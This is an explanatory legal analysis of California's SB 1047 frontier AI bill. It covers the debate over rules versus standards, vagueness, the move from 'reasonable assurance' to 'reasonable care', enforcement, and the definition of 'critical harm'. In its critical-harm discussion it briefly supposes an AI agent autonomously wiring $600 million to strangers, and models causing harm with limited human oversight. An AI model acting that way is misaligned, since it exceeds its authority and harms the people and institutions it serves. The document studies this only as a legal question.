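# Duties of reasonable care in frontier AI bills and the objection that they are too vague

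## Rules, standards and the California bill of 2024

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws about the most advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that a few companies train at great expense. Some aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking a power grid on its own. Drafters can specify the steps a developer must take, such as running certain tests, keeping certain records and securing certain files. Or they can require "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and let courts decide afterwards whether a developer took it.

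California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which relied mostly on a duty of reasonable care, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents of such duties call them too vague to follow and expect them to discourage AI development. Supporters reply that a fixed list of steps goes out of date, and that companies can complete the steps without making their AI safer.

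### Rules and standards

A rule is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, while a standard is one whose content a court settles case by case. The usual example of a rule is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) points out that only the car's speed bears on whether the driver broke it. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard for the same activity, and a court applying it must consider the rain, the traffic and the state of the brakes. The two can give opposite results, since someone doing 60 in thick fog obeys the limit but drives carelessly, and someone doing 70 on an empty desert road at noon breaks the limit but may be driving with reasonable care.

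*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule gets its content before people act and a standard only afterwards, and that most of the practical differences between them follow from this timing. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer for situations that have not yet arisen. Standards cost more to comply with and apply, because each person must predict how a court will judge and each court must work out the answer afresh. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

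Kaplow treated the difference between rules and standards as separate from how detailed a law is. People arguing about AI can easily miss this, because they often use "a clear rule" to mean "a short rule". A three-hundred-page testing code would be a rule in Kaplow's sense, but a small company might need several lawyers to follow it.

Kaplow's analysis offers some support for regulating frontier AI through standards. Few companies train such models and their techniques keep changing, so a legislature would spend heavily on detailed rules that applied to few companies and soon became outdated. Under a standard, however, those companies would have to make very expensive decisions before any court had ruled on what reasonable care required of them. Someone bears costs under either approach, and the analysis alone cannot settle who should.

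### Open texture

Rules leave some cases undecided because they are written in general words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the standard illustration, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. General words have a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra" of debatable cases that logic alone cannot settle, so someone has to decide them. Hart later called this feature of general words "open texture".

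Hart borrowed the phrase "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, who used it more narrowly. In 1945 Waismann was arguing against the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) quotes his examples at length, and none of them is about law. In one, chemists have defined gold exactly, say by the lines in its spectrum. If a substance passed every test for gold but also emitted a kind of radiation nobody had seen before, the definition would not settle whether it was gold, because the chemists had never considered such a case.

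Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague in everyday use, but a more exact definition can fix that. No definition can close gaps that nobody has foreseen. Shapiro and Roberts also cite a less fanciful example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" was definite enough until technology allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

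Scholars still disagree about how much of Waismann's idea Hart meant to adopt. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two were describing different phenomena, and attributes part of the confusion to the translation of Waismann's German phrase, which literally means "the porosity of concepts". The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was wrong to claim that law must have an open texture beyond that of its language.

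Another of Schauer's distinctions matters more for a duty of reasonable care. Hart's park rule has a clear centre and a fuzzy edge. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) describes some other laws as "penumbra all the way through", such as the ban on "unreasonable" searches in the US Constitution, the "best interests" of the child standard in custody decisions, and a traffic law that says only that driving must be "reasonable" and "prudent". The words of such laws may not pick out any clear cases by themselves. "Reasonable care" looks similar.

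That seems slightly too strong. A driver who shuts both eyes at high speed is not taking reasonable care, and neither is a developer who ignores its own tests showing that a model can design a pathogen and releases the model anyway. More importantly, Schauer sets precedent aside in making this point, although most of the content of reasonable care comes from precedent. Courts have decided so many cases about cars that lawyers can usually predict how the next one will go, but in 2024 there was no comparable body of decisions about frontier models.

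A clearly worded rule can also give the wrong result. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked how the rule against vehicles in the park would apply to patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the core of a rule without knowing its purpose. Schauer disagrees, arguing that the example is troubling only because the truck is so obviously a vehicle that the rule's clear language gives a silly result. On that view, a drafter who chooses a rule avoids one kind of uncertainty but runs a greater risk of covering the wrong cases or missing the right ones.

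### The elements of negligence

Reasonable care comes from the law of negligence, under which people who carelessly injure others must compensate them. LibreTexts' *Negligence* lists four elements that the person suing must establish: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by falling short of the required standard, the breach caused the harm, and the claimant suffered damage. Judges generally decide whether a duty exists and what standard applies, as Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* explains, and juries usually decide the rest. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), jurors must decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff suffered harm, and whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it. The companion instruction on breach, the Judicial Council of California's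 *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), has jurors compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same situation and does not list precautions.

Even without an AI bill, California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of SB 1047, listed that provision as existing law.

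### Senate Bill 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The outside groups promoting it, which California calls sponsors, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the trade associations that opposed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Amendments replaced an earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, among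 many other changes. The Assembly then passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models", meaning models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning that it trained the finished model on further data, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. When the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in April 2024, the bill's author believed that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar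 amounts would change only with inflation.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to add cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. It also had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", or safety plan, and publish a redacted version. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which the bill defined in terms of mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and comparable disasters. It also had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

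The Attorney General would also have enforced these duties by suing. For a violation that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for any later violation. For a model just over the threshold, that means about $10 million and $30 million. On its face, the text did not require such harm or threat for an injunction, so a court might have had to judge a developer's care before anything had gone wrong. An ordinary negligence claim for damages cannot be brought that early because it requires an injury.

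The bill used counts of computing operations and dollars to determine which companies it covered, and an open standard of reasonableness to determine how careful they had to be. It also included precise rules about conduct, the 72-hour deadline and the yearly audit, but these did little to specify how safe a model had to be.

The numbers did not remove every doubt about coverage either. Developers now often train models on text generated by other models, and the bill did not say whether the computing power used to generate that text counted towards the 10^26, so even this numerical rule had open texture. The bill also raised a problem like that of Fuller's truck. The developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, but read literally, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy that somebody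 altered for a few thousand dollars, perhaps to strip out its safeguards, seems to fall outside the definition. This was probably a slip, since it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted it.

### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's coverage test. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, in critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology and to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were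 heading.

Vagueness is not among these reasons. Newsom does not complain about the meaning of "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk", or say that developers could not tell what the law required. His closest remark is that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but there he is describing what he wanted from a law, not saying that this bill lacked it. His word "stringent" is a complaint about how much the bill demanded.

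Newsom mostly criticized the part of the bill that was a rule. He objected that it covered harmless uses of big models while missing dangerous small ones, which is the usual failing of a bright-line rule. His demand for adaptability is, if anything, an argument for standards. In the spring, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had complained that the coverage test was uncertain and that it confused size with risk. Newsom repeated only the second complaint in his veto.

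Newsom did not write in his veto message that reasonable care is too vague, so the veto cannot be cited as a verdict to that effect. The omission is limited evidence of his views, however, because a governor has no obligation to list every reason, and companies that disliked the liability provisions had lobbied hard. Newsom also agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", which later Californian legislation took up. Wiener's office responded that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

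### Three complaints in one word

The vagueness objection did have a life outside the veto message, and people who make it do not all mean the same thing.

Some critics who call a bill vague mean that it has *unclear wording*, so that a competent reader cannot tell what the text covers. For example, the March 2024 version of SB 1047 extended to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, as measured by commonly used benchmarks. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which otherwise sympathised with the bill, said that this lacked clarity and asked who would determine which benchmarks those were. Legislators removed the passage, and the final bill counts only operations and dollars. Better drafting can often fix unclear wording, at least where the drafter can foresee the doubtful cases.

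*Lack of fair notice* is the complaint that people who must obey a law cannot work out, before they act, what it forbids, even if its words are familiar. Montana once had a daytime speed law of the "reasonable and prudent" kind that Schauer mentions. Motorists understood the phrase but could not tell from it whether 85 miles per hour was too fast, and the state's supreme court struck the law down in 1998. American courts call such laws void for vagueness. The complaint is constitutional, and if it succeeds, the provision is invalid.

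Another complaint is *unpredictable liability*. A company may understand every word of a valid law and still be unable to predict what a jury would think, after a disaster, of precautions its engineers chose two years earlier, or how much the company would have to pay. This complaint underlies the warning of a chilling effect, in which firms abandon lawful and useful work for fear of being sued. The problem can arise even when the law is not a standard. A statute that made developers pay for every critical harm their models caused, however careful they had been, would be clear, but a developer's liability under it would be as hard to predict as the disasters themselves. Conversely, a safe harbour, which protects anyone who takes specified steps, can make liability far more predictable without changing the wording of the underlying duty.

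## From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In the version of SB 1047 that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2024, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" about a model if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. By June the bill used the phrase "reasonable assurance" instead. The duty of reasonable care came only in August, about two weeks before the final votes, in amendments that also changed when the state could punish a developer.

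### The June text and the final text

In early June the bill used "reasonable assurance" in two places. A developer could exempt a model from most of the bill's duties by giving reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability, but had to decide this before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found this confusing, and thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models altogether. Its amendments removed the exemption, which left the phrase only in the requirements for a developer's safety plan. The plan had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

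The June text's only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer could tell from this that it did not need to be certain, but not how confident it had to be.

| Subject | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | Compliance with the "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
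| Tests in the plan | Specific tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance that the risk is not unreasonable | A procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the risk is unreasonable |
| Safeguards before release | "Reasonable safeguards" against critical harm | "Reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Outside check | From 2028, an accredited auditor's certificate before release | From 2026, a yearly audit, with no certificate needed before release |
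| Ban on release | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |

The change to the safeguards clause was slight, because "reasonable safeguards" already suggests a comparison with what a sensible developer would do. The safety plan changed more. Under the June text, a developer had to name, before training, the tests and results that would justify confidence in a model. Under the final text, it had to name a careful method for finding out whether confidence was justified, and to record the specific tests and their results before release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can be iterative and that developers might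 not be able to specify their tests in advance.

### Confidence and conduct

Reasonable assurance concerns how well founded the confidence in a model is, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. When an engineer inspects an old bridge, evidence such as load tests and corrosion measurements determines whether there is reasonable assurance that the bridge will hold. To judge whether the engineer took reasonable care, we would compare the inspection with one that a competent engineer would have carried out.

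The two answers usually agree for bridges, because a competent inspection normally gives the engineer good reason either to trust the bridge or to close it. They can differ if some of the cables run inside concrete, where no instrument can reach them. The engineer may then have done everything right and still have little idea whether the bridge is safe.

In 2024, people testing frontier models often could not be sure that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that it is difficult to draw out everything a large language model can do, and that the industry was still working out how to do so. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if the model does not display it, the model may lack it or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

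The August amendment only partly replaced a test of confidence with a test of conduct. The final plan still had to be aimed at avoiding models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer could not comply by taking precautions unrelated to that risk. The drafting is also slightly odd, because the clause on the safety plan refers to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model, as if another provision had already created that duty. The closest requirement in the section is a catch-all at the end of the list of pre-training duties, which requires a developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures". Perhaps the drafters meant the general duty of care in negligence law.

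### The phrase in auditing and nuclear licensing

"Reasonable assurance" has a settled use in at least two other fields. An auditor who approves a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Auditing standards describe this as a high level of assurance, but not a guarantee. The auditor reaches it by collecting enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. For a less thorough review, accountants give only "limited assurance".

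Under federal regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant a plant an operating licence only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can operate without endangering public health and safety. The Commission's staff reach that finding by checking the plant against a large body of technical requirements.

Auditors and nuclear regulators can apply the phrase "reasonable assurance" because they have methods for doing so. Auditors have rules for sampling transactions and deciding which errors are large enough to matter, and nuclear regulators have engineering codes and decades of operating records. The definition in SB 1047 did not refer to either practice, and AI developers had no comparable methods. Their task was also harder than an auditor's, which is to give an opinion on existing accounts. The June bill required developers to write a plan before training that would provide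 assurance about a future model and about copies that other people might modify.

The one-line definition of "reasonable assurance" therefore allows both a stricter and a looser reading. The phrase could mean a high level of justified confidence, as it does in auditing, or as much confidence as the best current tests can support, however little that is.

### The letters

Many opponents attacked the assurance standard as if it were stricter than it was. According to Brookings, they said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and a letter from researchers at Caltech called the task "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that such certainty was impossible but replied that the bill had never required it, and thought the misreading had probably helped to remove the standard. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained more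 broadly in June of "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements", and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote in early August of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles".

Brookings was right about the text, but the opponents had a better argument available, which was that nobody yet knew how to give even the lesser assurance the bill did require. The problem was worst for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because the assurance had to cover modified copies they could not control. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, opponents called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

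Anthropic (2024) made the better argument, in a letter of July 23 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It refused to support the bill as it stood and objected to the combination of mandatory safety plans, with tests good enough for reasonable assurance, and the state's power to sue developers for large penalties over those plans even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this combination might suit a mature industry, but wrote that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research" and that the state might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety plan and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

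Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence, under which developers would have to write and publish safety plans, but the state would not prescribe or enforce their contents. Before any catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer failed to produce, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan would be a factor in whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

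In the letter, Anthropic also explained why developers should be held responsible for what others do with their models. Courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. By contrast, a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help, which Anthropic believes creates a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

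Anthropic asked for the words "reasonable care", but it wanted courts to apply them only after a disaster, whereas the legislature made them apply beforehand as well.

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on August 15 by 11 votes to 3, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The new text followed on August 19 and was changed again on August 22. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency that Anthropic had wanted to eliminate, and removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. They kept several provisions that Anthropic had opposed, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which it had wanted to extend to 15 days. More importantly for the standard of care, the final bill still regulated what the safety plan contained, since a plan with inadequate protections would not satisfy the duty.

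### The four factors

The final bill also gave courts some guidance on what to look at. Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's text listed considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's safety plan;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed the plan;
3. how the plan, and the way the developer carried it out, compared with what other companies with similarly powerful models had done;
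4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Because the factors were "not conclusive", a developer with an excellent plan could still lose its case and one with a mediocre plan could still win, so the list was not a safe harbour. The list also left out things a court would probably want to consider, such as the cost of a further precaution, though the wording did not prevent a court from considering them. A separate clause required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but following that guidance was not one of the four factors.

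Calvin presented the factors as an addition, and they were new to the statute's test of liability, but most of their content had already appeared in the June text. That text required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that took account of five factors, and the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore the instructions. The five factors included how rigorous the safety plan was, how it compared with comparable developers' plans, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks.

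One of the June factors covered both whether the developer had complied with its plan and whether full compliance "might plausibly have avoided causing a particular harm". The final list dropped the second part. This was an important change, but it makes sense for a provision that courts might have to apply before any harm had happened. In a suit for damages, a court would presumably still have had to consider causation separately.

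### How each side read the change

Supporters described the amendment mainly as a move to a familiar legal standard. Calvin justified it by saying that models can behave unexpectedly, so developers cannot foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Senator Wiener told the press that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, signed by professors, argued that liability was not unprecedented because AI developers already had a duty to take reasonable care.

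That last argument is reassuring to companies, but it leaves supporters with the awkward task of explaining what the bill would add. The standard of care itself would add fairly little if it only repeated what negligence law already required. The bill's main additions were the published plans, the audits, the ban on release and the Attorney General's power to go to court before anyone was hurt.

Brookings gave the most balanced short assessment, judging that reasonable assurance had probably demanded more care and more confidence than reasonable care, but was less well established, since reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. It said the likely result of the change was "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". The point about rigor seems right, but the one about legal certainty needs qualifying, given the lack of court decisions about frontier models.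 A developer's lawyer would have known how a court decides a negligence case, but not how many weeks of testing it would expect before a release.

Some critics still opposed the bill after the amendments. In an August 19 letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged "additional flexibility and clarity" but found substantial problems with the bill's underlying construction. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener two days later without mentioning reasonable assurance or reasonable care. It mainly objected that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness, which the federal government should handle. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

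Complaints about ambiguity continued. NetChoice, a trade association, and its allies warned in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that "regulatory ambiguity" would chill investment. They had just given the example of the "average market price" of computing power, which helped determine whether the bill covered a model. The strength of that complaint did not depend on which standard of care the bill used.

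The more pointed criticism came from Anthropic, which by then was leaning towards the bill. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended version as halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It remained uneasy about the audits, because auditors had to measure compliance with all of the developer's duties, including those of "reasonable care". A private auditor would therefore have to decide every year whether a developer had been careful enough, with no accident to examine and no court decisions to consult. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but wrote that the language "has enough ambiguity to raise concerns".

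A negligence standard is hard to apply in a yearly inspection because juries normally apply reasonable care to a single event, with the injury and its causes in front of them. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to issue binding regulations for auditors, and Anthropic accepted that good regulations could produce well-defined standards.

### The ban on release

The strictest part of the final bill, section 22603(c), did not mention care. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The four factors were for deciding whether a developer had "exercised reasonable care", so by their terms they did not apply to this ban. A developer could take every precaution that a careful company would take, find that its model still posed an unreasonable risk, and be unable to release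 it lawfully.

The ban had become firmer in June. A previous draft had told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that, under the dictionary definition, this arguably required only that a developer try its best, so its amendments replaced the word with a plain prohibition. In August, however, legislators turned the assurance standard into a duty of effort.

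The ban had also changed in two other ways by the final version. In June it had applied to an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, and in August to a risk that it "will" do so. This shifted the focus from what a model is able to do to what is likely to happen once people have it, so a developer with strong safeguards around a capable model would have found the later wording easier to meet. The second change broadened the ban. The June version had covered only commercial or public use and release, whereas the final one covered any use that was not exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. It would have prevented a company from using a dangerous model to work on its own software, even without selling access to it.

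The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill that supporters used, explained it as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is close to circular. This also leaves open how a court should judge the risk, which determines how strict the ban is. If a court judged it by what a careful developer would have known at the time, the ban would add little to the duty of care. If it judged by how dangerous the model really was, a developer could break the law through no fault of its own. The first reading fits better with how lawyers usually talk about risk, but the ban adds more to the duty of care under the second, which may be why the drafters kept it as a separate provision.

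### When the Attorney General could sue

Newspapers and analysts often wrote that the August amendments stopped the Attorney General from suing before a disaster. Silicon Republic reported that the state could not sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophic event, though it could ask a company to cease a dangerous operation. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* went further, reporting that the legislature had removed language about legal action by the Attorney General. Brookings wrote more carefully that the Attorney General could sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred", and considered this the most significant amendment.

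The final text does not support any of these versions. Section 22606(a) of the California Legislature's bill allowed the Attorney General to bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter" and listed what the state could recover. The first item was the civil penalty on developers, which required harm or an imminent threat. "Injunctive or declaratory relief" was a separate item and did not have that condition. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires.

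The summaries were too narrow even as descriptions of the penalties. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a violation that injured one person would have been enough for a penalty.

People close to the negotiations distinguished the limit on civil penalties from the rules for injunctions. Calvin described them as two separate amendments. Anthropic complained that the state could still use injunctions to enforce every part of the bill, even before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach".

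The common summary looks even odder when the August text is compared with June's. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text allowed injunctions, damages and orders to shut a model down only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The committee mentioned no such limit on civil penalties, which could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. By August the condition applied to the penalties instead of the injunctions, and the penalties were a percentage of the cost of computing power alone. The state could no longer fine a developer for carelessness that had not yet endangered anyone, though on paper it could more freely ask a court to stop that developer.

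How much freer is uncertain. Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which makes the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". An Attorney General who could show only a badly written safety plan would probably have lost. The common claim is therefore roughly right about how often the state would have sued early, but wrong about whether it could.

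### A developer who cannot tell

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a model that turns out to be unusually good at virology. The developer's staff run every known test for dangerous abilities. Two outside teams try for six weeks to get the model to help design a pathogen, and both fail. But the model completes several steps that earlier models could not, and nobody knows whether a more skilled user would get further or whether a little fine-tuning would bring out the missing ability. The developer's scientists cannot honestly say whether the model is dangerous.

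This developer would struggle to comply with the June text. Its safety plan had to identify tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance, and it now turns out that no known tests are sufficient. The line about "full certainty or practical certainty" does not help, because the developer is more than slightly short of certainty. It might have complied with a plan that treated inconclusive results as a reason to hold the model back. Its lawyers could also argue for the looser reading, on which reasonable assurance means whatever assurance the best available tests can give. But that reading makes the standard easier to meet the less anyone knows about testing, which is odd for a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

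Under reasonable care the developer's position is much better, though not safe. The thorough testing counts strongly in its favour on the fourth factor, and probably on the third if its competitors do less. But care also includes how people act when doubts remain. A pharmacist who cannot read a prescription should not guess at the dose, even after studying the handwriting, checking the patient's records and telephoning the doctor without getting an answer. A court might similarly conclude that a careful developer would have released the model to a few vetted users first, or waited. Or it might conclude that strong safeguards and close monitoring were enough.

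The ban on release depends on the size of the risk, which diligence does not reduce. If the scientists thought the model had a one in a hundred chance of leading to mass casualties, most people would call the risk unreasonable however careful the testing had been, though they probably would not at one in a billion. The developer in this example cannot give a trustworthy estimate, and the bill did not specify how a court should treat a risk of unknown size.

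If the developer goes ahead, it must send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of release. In it, the developer must assess the risk that following the safety plan "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. The Attorney General can then ask a court to stop the release, but must show, mainly from the same inconclusive tests, that the law has been broken and that there is a threat of irreparable injury.

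Under the June text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of $15 million or more by showing that the developer's plan did not provide well-founded confidence in the model. The developer's own uncertainty would have been strong evidence of this, whereas under the final text it would have made the state's case harder to prove.

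## What counts as a critical harm

The duties of care in SB 1047 and its ban on release all concerned the risk of a "critical harm", so a developer could not tell how careful to be without knowing which disasters counted. Under the California Legislature's final text, a covered model or a derivative of one had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, and the harm had to fall into one of four categories:

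1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them;
3. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if its conduct led to death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence had a human committed it;
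4. "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity".

### Open words in the definition

The definition sets a dollar threshold of $500 million, which would have risen with inflation, but gives no number for "mass casualties." Soldiers count the wounded as casualties, and emergency planners call an event a mass casualty incident when it injures more people than local services can treat, which in a small town might mean a dozen. The dollar figure can be used to estimate a number, though nothing in the bill told courts to do so. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it weighs the cost of safety measures, and at that rate $500 million corresponds to roughly 40 deaths.

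The missing casualty threshold probably mattered less than it seems. A developer assessing whether its model could help someone make nerve gas cannot distinguish a risk of 30 deaths from a risk of 300. The threshold would matter more after a small attack, when lawyers might argue over whether twelve deaths were enough. Even then, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty without winning that argument, because penalties did not require a critical harm.

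"Critical infrastructure" meant systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health in the state. The power grid plainly qualifies, but it is debatable whether a company that runs payrolls for half the state's employers does.

The category about crimes has a less obvious problem. A court would have had to imagine a human in the model's place without knowing what that human was thinking. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's accounts wires $600 million to strangers, who disappear with it. A human who did this would be a thief only if they did it deliberately, not by honest mistake. The June text specified a human "with the requisite mental state", so a court could assume the intent. The final text lacks those words. A court might still have assumed intent, or it might have looked for something like intent in the model.

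### How courts read a catch-all

The last category is a catch-all that, read literally, could cover almost anything terrible. But courts usually interpret general words at the end of a list to cover only things that resemble the items before them, a principle called *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind").

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Yates v. United States* (2015) is an example. A fisherman had his crew throw undersized grouper overboard to hide them from inspectors, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". A fish is a tangible object, but a majority of the justices held that the law did not cover it. According to the lead opinion, "tangible object" meant an object that people use to store information, because it came after "record" and "document".

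SB 1047's catch-all covered only harms to public safety and security that were comparable in severity to those in the first three categories. If terrorists used a model to plan the bombing of a dam and thousands drowned, the first three categories would not apply, because the attack involved ordinary explosives and humans were in charge throughout, but the catch-all almost certainly would. The catch-all would not apply to a model that destroyed a company's reputation, however much money the shareholders lost.

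A popular chatbot whose bad medical advice contributes to several hundred deaths falls between these cases. The severity is comparable, but every listed harm involves a weapon, an attack or a crime, and this one does not. A court could reasonably rule either way. The catch-all left this doubt in the definition, but without it the bill would not have covered any catastrophe its drafters failed to foresee, which is the problem Waismann raised about definitions in general.

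### From the spring version to the final text

The spring version of the bill used the term "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had this capability if people could use it to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this test might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The sponsors had only wanted to exclude information that was easy to find elsewhere, so the committee's June amendments replaced the test with an exclusion for "publicly accessible" information.

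The final text narrowed the definition in some places. It changed "enabled" to "materially enabled", added two more exclusions, and limited the cyberattack category to cases where a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions.

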